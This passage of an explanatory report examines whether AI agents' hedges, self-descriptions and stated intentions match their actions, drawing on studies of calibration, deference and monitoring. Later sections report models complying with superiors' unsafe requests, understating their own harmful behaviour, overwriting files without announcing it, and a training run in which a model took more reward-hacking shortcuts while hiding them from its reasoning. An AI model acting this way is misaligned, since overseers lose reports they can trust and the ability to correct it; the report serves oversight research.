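The engineer's messages can also affect how much an agent hedges. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a paper by a high-school student, describes an experiment in which three small models answered 100 questions, half of opinion ("Is remote work better than office work?") and half of fact ("Who wrote Hamlet?"). Each model answered every question in three versions. One invited caveats, one had nothing added, and one ended "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o-mini scored the 900 answers for hedging from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

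| Addition to the question | Average hedging, opinion | Average hedging, fact |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to add caveats | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 1.59 | 0.07 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed most, from an average of 1.99 when the user invited caveats to 0.26 when the user demanded a straight answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 1.53 to 0.25, and GPT-4o-mini from 1.26 to 0.13. The differences between the models nearly disappeared when the user demanded a straight answer. Comparing two agents' hedges could therefore give different results depending on who was talking to them.

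The experiment has several weaknesses. Each model answered each version only once, and GPT-4o-mini scored its own answers along with the others. A human rater who checked 100 answers gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 67 of them. The statistical analysis also treats the answers as independent, although each question appears nine times. These problems make the exact figures uncertain but probably don't explain such a large effect.

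A bigger problem with the experiment is that "No maybes, no qualifiers" is close to an instruction not to hedge. The results mainly show that models follow instructions about style, not that a brusque tone has the same effect. In at least one answer, the wording of the verdict came from the request. Claude said that eating meat was unethical and then added, "You asked for no qualifiers, so I removed them. But that was misleading."

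A commanding message can make an agent both hedge less and ask for approval less often. If the engineer writes "Just fix the checkout, no maybes", the agent may take "no maybes" as an instruction not to hedge and "Just fix the checkout" as permission to go ahead. The experiment involved only questions and answers, with no action to approve, so it can't show how much each part would matter.

### Agents in senior and junior roles

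Developers often give a model a role, such as "You are a helpful coding assistant". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, even one sentence of this kind can affect the model's behaviour and tone. Among people, rank has small effects on wording. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested whether assigned rank has similar effects on models, using conversations between agents in 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, and lead developer and junior developer.

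The researchers' language measures included pronoun use. Earlier research on small groups of people had found that leaders say "we" more and "I" less than others. To measure behaviour, the researchers had one agent make an unsafe or inappropriate request of the other, such as "Tell me a dirty joke", and used GPT-5 to judge whether the other agent complied. This test shows whether an agent gives way to rank, but obeying a superior's improper request is different from leaving a decision to the person entitled to make it.

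The table's pronoun columns give the rate in the senior role minus the rate in the junior role, in percentage points of all words. The last column shows how much more often agents complied when the request came from a superior.

| Model | "I", "me", "my" | "We", "us", "our" | Extra compliance with superiors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.09 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
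| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | about 0 | 3.4 |
| Phi | 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.66 | 0.72 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | −0.38 | 0.56 | 2.2 |

All six models complied more with superiors, but their pronoun use predicted poorly how much more. GPT-4.1 had the largest gaps on every measure. Qwen used pronouns the same way in both roles, yet had the second-largest compliance gap. GPT-5's pronouns differed far more between roles than the Llama models' did, but its compliance gap was about the same as theirs.

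Vijjini and colleagues also measured how much each agent adapted its use of small words, such as articles and prepositions, to match its partner's. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that junior agents did this more than senior ones. But the difference was not statistically significant, so this measure is no better as a sign of rank.

Two Mistral models of different sizes behaved differently, but their wording was nearly the same. The model with 7 billion parameters complied with 6.5% of requests from superiors and 3.2% of those from subordinates. The model with 24 billion complied with 2.2% and 2.4%, so the effect of rank had disappeared. Both models still used "I" slightly less in the senior role, by 0.09 points in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger.

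The researchers also tried to remove the effects with instructions. When they told GPT-5 to show no harmful compliance, it complied with at most 0.3% of requests from either rank. When they told it to show no pronoun effect, it still said "we" more often as a superior, by 0.69 points. This suggests that GPT-5's compliance was easier to control than its pronouns. But they gave the two instructions in separate runs, so the results don't show compliance falling while pronouns stay the same within a conversation.

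The compliance figures are somewhat uncertain because human annotators agreed with the GPT-5 judge in only about four cases out of five, and the differences between ranks are a few percentage points. Some numbers in the paper also conflict. For Llama 3.1 70B, the compliance gap is 2.1 points in one table and 1.1 in another.

GPT-4.1 used "I", "me" and "my" about 40% more often in the junior role than in the senior one. If a developer casts the shop's agent as a junior programmer, it may therefore begin more sentences with "I". An engineer who takes "I'll" as a sign of independence might then become suspicious of an agent that was acting as a subordinate.

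### Holding the other influences constant

The engineer can separate the effect of a new model from that of a new prompt by running both models with both prompts on the same test tasks. Suppose the old model with the old prompt makes 60 requests for permission per 10,000 words, and the new model with the new prompt makes 40. If the old model makes 42 with the new prompt, and the new model makes 58 with the old prompt, nearly all of the drop comes from the prompt. The engineer would then need to check whether the prompt changed the agent's style or its permissions. The mixed pairs help to find the cause, but they don't show how either agent would normally write, because a prompt written for one model may suit another badly.

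| Influence | What it can do to wording | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-5 used about a third more obligation modals than GPT-4o in replies to the same posts | Run both versions on the same tasks with the same prompt |
| System prompt | Can add announcements, remove hedges and offers, or ban particular words | Save every version with its date, and compare runs that share one |
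| User's style | A demand for a straight answer removed most hedges on matters of opinion | Replay the same user messages to each agent |
| Genre | GPT-4o used obligation modals over three times as often in essays as in stories | Count plans, requests and summaries separately |
| Role | GPT-4.1 said "I" more and "we" less as a subordinate | Keep the descriptions of the agent and the user the same |
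| Language | Changes which forms there are to count; Hart and colleagues tested only English | Compare logs in one language, or check a separate word list for each |

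## Whether hedges express uncertainty, and whether uncertainty means deference

Suppose the engineer has run the old and new models on the same tasks with the same prompt, and the new one still hedges less. To conclude that the new model is more certain and therefore consults people less, the engineer has to assume that a model's hedges follow its internal uncertainty and that an uncertain model leaves more decisions to people. Researchers have tested the first assumption many times, though mostly on short factual questions. They have tested the second less, and the results so far give it little support.

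### Estimating confidence and scoring words

Researchers cannot look up how sure a model is, so they estimate it. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) put the same question to a model 20 more times and had another model check which of the new answers contradicted the original. The model's internal confidence is the share of new answers that did not contradict the original. If the shop's agent writes that an old index is unused, and 5 of 20 new answers from the same point in the log contradict this, its internal confidence in the claim is 0.75.

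Another method uses activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts. For a small Qwen model, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

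Resampling and probing can disagree about whether a model is uncertain. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model repeats the same wrong answer to a maths question while its activations resemble those of an uncertain model. Resampling would make this model look confident, but a probe might not.

Researchers also need a way to score the wording. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the model's wording. An unhedged claim scores about 1, and "probably" might score 0.7. They used Google's Gemini Ultra to assign the scores, which generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret such phrases. The method did less well in a later test with more varied hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared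 scoring methods with human ratings from 0 to 100. The earlier method, run on GPT-5, had a typical error of about 17 points, compared with about 7 for a much smaller model trained on human ratings.

### The faithfulness score

Faithful calibration is agreement between the confidence a model's words convey and its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues score a response with this formula:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all the claims in the response

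Suppose the agent writes, "The backup is complete, and the old index is probably unused." The first claim has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1. If 12 of 20 fresh answers are consistent with it, confidence is 0.6 and the gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.4. The second claim has a decisiveness of 0.7 because of "probably". If 18 of 20 answers are consistent with it, confidence is 0.9 and the gap is 0.2. The average gap is 0.3, so the response scores 0.7.

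The agent left out a hedge it needed and included one it didn't need. If it dropped "probably", the second gap would shrink to 0.1 and the score would rise to 0.75, so removing a hedge can make a log more faithful.

With a simple average of these scores, a model given easy questions could score well without ever hedging. If its internal confidence averaged 0.9, for example, it could score 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore also use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts responses into ten bands of internal confidence and gives each band equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.95 in the top band and 0.05 in the bottom one, and averages 0.5 across all ten. Researchers take a score of 0.5 to mean that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, and 1 to mean that the two agree perfectly.

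But a model can also score above 0.5 with hedges that carry no information. If it attached "possibly" to every answer, and readers took that to mean 0.5, the average gap would be 0.25 and its cMFG would be 0.75. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the related point that readers learn nothing about any particular answer from uniform hedging. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the model varies its hedges.

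In the 2024 tests, five models from OpenAI and Google scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without special instructions, because they hardly ever hedged. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but decisiveness and confidence were still only weakly correlated. Those models are long out of date, but *MetaFaith* (2025) reports similar results for later models, with scores near or below 0.5 by default and gains of up to 0.2 from prompting.

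### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

These scores assume that models and people use "perhaps" to express the same level of confidence. A model might instead use "perhaps" only when its confidence is 90%, which would mislead new readers but be useful to those who had learned the pattern. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, even if they use them differently from people. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they used resampled answers to calculate the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

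Within one dataset, each model's hedges had fairly stable meanings. A model's confidence in a sentence differed from the usual value for that hedge by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan took the usual value from a different dataset, the average difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who had learned GPT-5's hedges on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence on another by about 26 percentage points on average.

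The next table covers the five models for which Liu and Cohan highlight the effect of leaving out unhedged sentences. The last two columns show how closely the datasets matched in their order of markers, from least to most confident. A value of 1 means the order was always the same, and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Agreement in order, all markers | Agreement in order, hedges only |
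|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For four of the five, much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Average confidence was also similar across hedges, and larger models were more consistent but separated their hedges even less. An engineer would therefore do better to count the claims that contain any hedge than to track a shift from "perhaps" to "probably".

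What even that count means depends on the task. For eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a given marker correlated at 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset. A model that writes "I think" tends to be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. If the shop's agent moved to harder work and used "I think" as often as before, it might still be less sure of what it wrote.

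All of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most research on models' uncertainty still concerns single questions, although companies increasingly use models as agents. Liu and Cohan add that hedges may not capture all the uncertainty in longer reasoning.

### Hedges in seven languages

Readers also vary in how they interpret hedges. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected 560 answers with expressions of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Seven to ten people per language gave the lowest and highest probability that each answer suggested to them. Their ranges were 22 to 29 percentage points wide on average, so treating "probably" as exactly 0.7 is a simplification.

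Italian and Hindi readers gave higher probabilities than most others to the least confident phrases, and Japanese readers gave lower ones to the most confident phrases. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of these differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

The researchers then tested 23 versions of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They measured calibration, or how closely confidence matched the share of correct answers. Calibration was best in English, though the difference from French was not statistically significant. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options were the best-calibrated measure of confidence, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, and last the percentages the models stated when asked.

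In a smaller test without answer options, hedges did better than the probabilities of the words in the answer, but their average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 0.49, against 0.54 for word probabilities. If a company's logs switch from English to Japanese, a change in hedging could come from differences in how well the model hedges in each language or in how people read those hedges.

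### Where stated confidence comes from

Miao and Ungar looked for the mismatch inside three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Along with the probe for accuracy, they trained one to predict the confidence a model would state, from 0 to 100. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite. For the Qwen model, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the signal for how likely the model was to be right was nearly unrelated to the signal for how confident it would claim to be.

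Any two random directions in so large a space would also be nearly at right angles, so a low cosine alone doesn't show that the model represents the signals separately. Miao and Ungar therefore compared groups of ten directions for each signal and found the groups almost as far apart as random ones. Both comparisons support the view that the model has information about its accuracy that its wording doesn't reflect.

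The relationship also changed with the task. Miao and Ungar used a different method to find the directions and measured a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning the two directions were largely opposite. An agent that works on a database and comments on its own progress is probably closer to the second case.

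Miao and Ungar could also change the models' stated confidence. Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to Mistral's activations raised its average stated confidence on maths problems from 23% to 99%. The model was only rating the problems, not solving them, so its ability stayed the same.

They then used this technique, called steering, to push the model's stated confidence on each question towards the accuracy probe's estimate of its chance of success. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their figures show improvements of 3.4 to 10.6 times.

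This experiment used percentages, which were the worst-calibrated form of confidence in Terranova and colleagues' tests, so hedges may be more closely related to accuracy than these results suggest. The results may also differ for much larger models.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

Unfaithful hedging may just reflect how companies have trained models so far. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, showed that extra training can reduce it. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it. Another model then rewrote each answer to include a matching phrase, such as "possible" for a confidence between 0.4 and 0.55 or "very likely" for one between 0.8 and 0.9. The researchers trained the original model on these rewritten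 answers, which taught it to describe its own consistency without showing it which answers were correct.

The table shows cMFG scores on new questions from the same dataset.

| Model | No instruction | Told to hedge when uncertain | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, scoring 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

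OLMo 2 13B's hedges carried information about its confidence. A model could score 0.75 by hedging everything equally, but OLMo 2 13B used the whole range of phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". If it had assigned the same phrases to its answers at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, taking the midpoint of each phrase's range. The hedges could still sound odd, since it labelled more than half of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". Its overconfident phrases were less reliable, and "very likely" was especially common among the answers for which training had made matters worse.

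Such training would cause many false alarms for someone comparing logs. The model went from hedging almost nothing to hedging almost every answer, although the answers themselves hardly changed. Eikema and colleagues also tried a different list of phrases, including "maybe" and "good chance", and got a slightly better score of 0.80. Two versions of a model could therefore be equally uncertain and equally faithful while using almost none of the same hedges.

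A hedge may also come from a different model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts the estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong, and has an editing model insert a suitable hedge. This improved calibration by up to 58%. They also report up to 66% better "faithfulness", by which they mean agreement with whether the answer was correct, not with the model's internal confidence. If a company added such an editor to its agent, the hedges in the log would reflect the agent's past accuracy, whatever the agent had written.

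### Unsure and acting, sure and asking

Even an accurate hedge shows the engineer only that the agent has doubts, not what it will do about them. The agent might write "I'm only half sure this index is unused" and then delete the index. It might also be certain that a migration will succeed and still ask before running it, because the engineer has reserved the decision.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the doubts they express. Ten models could answer each question or decline. They gained one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and lost between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, depending on the penalty the researchers set. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, because the threshold is the penalty divided by one more than the penalty.

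The models almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of about 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, but it made the choice that its stated confidence called for only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues point out that stated confidence may not be a model's real confidence, so the models may have been surer than they claimed. Either way, someone reading a log could not have used the expressed doubt to predict what the model did.

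Declining to answer a quiz question is also different from leaving a decision to a person. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks closer to their usual work, in which the evidence contradicted what the model believed or two sources disagreed. They checked whether each agent noticed the conflict, used a tool to investigate it, and told the user about any remaining doubt in its final answer. Mentions of the conflicting answers were most common in the first tenth of a run. Some of the more accurate agents noticed a conflict but gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any uncertainty. Prompting agents to be more open often made them admit doubt more, but also made them less accurate.

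Doubt can also disappear between steps of a task. *LProp* (2026) describes how a summary may keep a result but omit its uncertainty, so that a tentative judgement is treated as reliable in later steps. The shop's agent could start with "the index is perhaps unused", shorten this in its notes to "index unused", and end with "I'll delete the index now". The last line has no hedge, although nothing has made the claim more certain.

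An agent that responds to its doubts may still not involve the engineer. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes agents that decline to act, look for the source of the doubt, or ask a clarifying question. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's uncertainty should govern when it uses tools such as search. If the agent isn't sure whether anything uses the old index, it can check the database's records itself. It would then hedge and ask less, without taking away any decision the engineer wanted to make.

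How often an uncertain agent asks for clarification can also depend on a threshold that a developer chose. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rates how much the user's request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and separately rates its confidence in its next action. If the first rating reaches the threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. Suppose an engineer writes "clean up the orders table" and the agent rates the request at 0.6. With the same uncertainty, the agent asks what to delete if the threshold is 0.5 and goes ahead if it is 0.7.

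A clarifying question like this asks for missing information, which Pochampally separates from asking for permission. "Delete last year's orders" needs little clarification, but the agent would still have to ask before acting if the engineer had told it never to delete anything without permission.

### Considerate wording and giving in

People also hedge out of consideration for someone who disagrees with them. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive speaker might also acknowledge the other person's reasons or emphasise points of agreement.

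*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) scores receptive wording separately from "substantive deference", in which a model changes its judgement to suit the user. An agent can leave a decision to the engineer without deferring in this sense. For instance, it can say that postponing a migration is a mistake and still postpone it because the engineer chose to.

The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged every case twice, once as the poster told it and once in a neutral third-person version. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the poster less in the first-person version, 0 if it blamed them more, and 0.5 if it blamed them equally in both. An average of 0.5 means the model did not lean towards the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all averaged between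 0.47 and 0.50, but GPT-5.6 Terra's wording was much more receptive than that of the other two. A reader who took receptive wording as a sign of giving in would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.6 Terra gave in the most.

Isley and colleagues then tried two ways to make the two less receptive models more receptive. In one, they told the models to be more receptive. In the other, the model wrote its answer first and then reworded it without changing the judgement.

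| Model | Deference score at the start | Told to be more receptive | Judgement first, then rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Both approaches made the wording more receptive, but a direct instruction also made the models side with the user more often. Whether a change in wording comes with a change in judgement may therefore depend on how the developer makes it. The researchers measured receptiveness as a whole, so they can't show what hedges alone would do. Their automatic score for receptiveness also correlated only moderately (0.48) with human ratings.

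## Whether agents' accounts of themselves match their actions

Agents also describe their own conduct directly. At the start of a job, the shop's agent might write "I always ask before changing live data", which is a general description. Just before a step it might write "I'll run the migration now", which states an intention, and afterwards "I ran the migration", which reports an action. The agent has different information in each case. A general description covers situations the agent hasn't met yet, whereas a report can draw on tool results still in its context, the text a model can see as it writes.

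### "I always ask first"

Researchers usually test general self-descriptions by giving a model a questionnaire about itself and then a task. The models in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) described their personalities consistently, but their answers did not reliably predict what they did. The link between a trait and behaviour went in the expected direction only 45% to 62% of the time, depending on the trait. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched its tasks more closely to the questionnaire by building test scenarios from the questionnaire's statements, but self-descriptions still predicted behaviour poorly across 25 models and four traits.

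The best evidence of agreement comes from questions about specific intentions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models to rate statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" before a card game that measures risk-taking. They ran each model about 54 times on each task, varying the system prompt, the sampling settings and a suggested approach, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They then checked whether runs with stronger stated intentions also showed more of the matching behaviour.

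When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation on three of the four tasks was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
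| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped answers in runs where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate. The correlation for a large Qwen model fell from 0.72 to −0.14. On sycophancy, the models described themselves similarly in both set-ups but behaved differently, so Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the visible questionnaire had influenced their behaviour. If the shop's agent writes "I always ask first" near the start of a run, the sentence may therefore act partly as an instruction to the agent, making it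 more likely to ask during the rest of that run without affecting the next one.

Giving the models characters to play made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it. Similarly, telling an agent to be a cautious junior engineer may make its statements about caution more consistent without making it act more cautiously.

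### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

An agent may describe itself accurately without having any special knowledge of itself. One that writes "I sometimes skip confirmation on long tasks" could be repeating what its training text says about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by changing whom the question was about. They used nine evaluations and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. The newest included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

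Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models predicted the rate for each condition, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
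|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, after seeing the same results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
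| Other models on themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped predict the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Other models' predictions about themselves were at least as good a guide to its behaviour as its own predictions, and the best guide was how those other models actually behaved.

A model that gives the same answer for every condition scores zero under this method, so an agent that said "I always ask first" and did ask 98% of the time would get no credit. The low correlations mean that models are bad at predicting when their behaviour will change, but they don't measure how well models predict their overall rate of misbehaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also measured this and found that models understated their harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average. Where a high rate was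 harmful, models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An engineer should therefore expect agents to claim more restraint than they show.

Of the nine evaluations, the two closest to deference tested whether agents break the policies they work under. The models differed a great deal in when they did this, so there were differences for their self-descriptions to capture, but those descriptions correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08. Showing the models the test questions raised the correlations to 0.11 and 0.22. The questions contained only the opening of each task, so the models also had to predict how a long interaction would go.

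The newest models were not significantly better at describing themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. Some of them behaved so uniformly on the agent tests that there was no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether these models would behave as well outside a test or had recognised that they were being tested.

Other researchers have found some signs of self-knowledge. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts did better than other models trained to predict the same answers. Critics replied that a model is good at predicting any model similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself. The paper accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but does not treat this as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

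The two sets of findings may be compatible, because predicting one answer to one prompt is a different task from predicting a rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may compute something about its next answer before writing it, but that no single computation contains its rate of asking permission across hundreds of situations. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so a model could be describing how it behaved before training. If the shop's agent learned from old logs that it asks before 60% of risky steps, the same training might have changed the true rate to 40% or 80%.

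### Intentions before a command

An agent should find it easier to state correctly what it is about to do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that people can look for an intention to misbehave in models' written reasoning, although some misbehaviour will escape notice. This depends on the agent writing down its intention, which one agent often didn't do in a study that the interpretability company Goodfire published in September 2026.

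In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati gave the model real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. In the main set of 300 runs, the agent could change files only by typing commands. The user asked for a fix in 200 runs. In the other 100, the user asked only for a diagnosis in a new file and told the agent not to modify or delete existing files. After every command, software compared the project's files with a snapshot from the start of the run, so the record of changes did not depend on the agent's account.

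The agent ran 7,914 commands, and 546 of them overwrote at least one existing file. Although the model was on its highest reasoning setting, its reasoning was empty before 50.3% of all commands and 58.4% of the overwrites. The reasoning it did write was mostly about what the code should do and seldom mentioned that the agent was about to change a file.

An agent's announcement may not describe its next command. In one run, the agent wrote "Now I'll apply the same changes to this checkout" (a checkout is a working copy of the code), but the command that followed only read two files. The next command, which had no reasoning before it, tried to make the changes and failed because the agent had switched to the wrong folder. The agent then found the mistake, wrote "Oops. Rerun without that", and overwrote three files. Someone who matched each "I'll" to the next command would link the announcement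 to a harmless step and find no announcement for the overwrite.

Sarfati trained a linear probe to predict overwrites from the model's activations after the agent had begun a tool call but before it had written any of the command. Sarfati trained the probe on eight of the projects and tested it on the other four.

An earlier probe had scored well mainly by detecting which tool the agent was about to use. To prevent this, Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type, from a similar point in a different run. Sarfati measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen overwrite higher than a randomly chosen harmless command. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The new probe scored 0.986 on 350 test commands. A probe that had learned only to recognise Python commands, which made up most of the overwrites, scored 0.65.

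On the 156 test commands preceded by reasoning, Sarfati compared the probe with four methods that used only the reasoning text.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.994 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge | 0.893 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.893 |
| Keyword list with weights learned from examples | 0.786 |
| Fixed keyword list | 0.635 |

For the other 194 commands, the probe scored 0.978, and the text methods had nothing to read.

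A score of 0.893 means that the reasoning usually gave some indication of what was coming, but the reasoning is harder to use as an alarm. At a setting that allowed one false alarm among the 92 harmless commands, the probe flagged 62 of the 64 overwrites, the word-count classifier nine and the judge six. The judge's most confident false alarms were often fair readings of the text, because the agent had promised an edit that then failed or changed a file outside the project. The fixed keyword list, the method closest to a search for "I'll" or "may I", did only slightly better than guessing.

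None of the text methods used messages that the agent wrote between its reasoning and a command, such as the announcement about the checkout. Someone reading the full log would therefore have had somewhat more information.

The study also has no example of an agent doing something forbidden. In the 100 runs where the user had ruled out changes to existing files, the agent ran 2,110 commands without overwriting a file. It also overwrote none in an earlier set of runs with 2,864 commands. Every overwrite that Sarfati measured was therefore allowed, and the model's activations before a forbidden one might look different. Since the agent had nothing to hide, its empty reasoning is not a sign of concealment either.

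The probe detects that the agent is about to change an existing file, but not whether anyone has given permission, so the engineer would still have to compare the change with the instructions. It also flagged 10 of 600 commands from the diagnosis runs. Those runs had about 21 commands each, so an obedient agent would set off a false alarm in roughly one run out of three.

### When training changes the reasoning

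GLM-5.3-Flash often wrote nothing about a step that it was free to mention. Training can also discourage a model from mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer reward hacking or by no longer writing about it.

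According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

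If shortcuts as a whole also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen it fall by 61% and concluded that the model was becoming more honest in its work, when it was taking more shortcuts and hiding more of them.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

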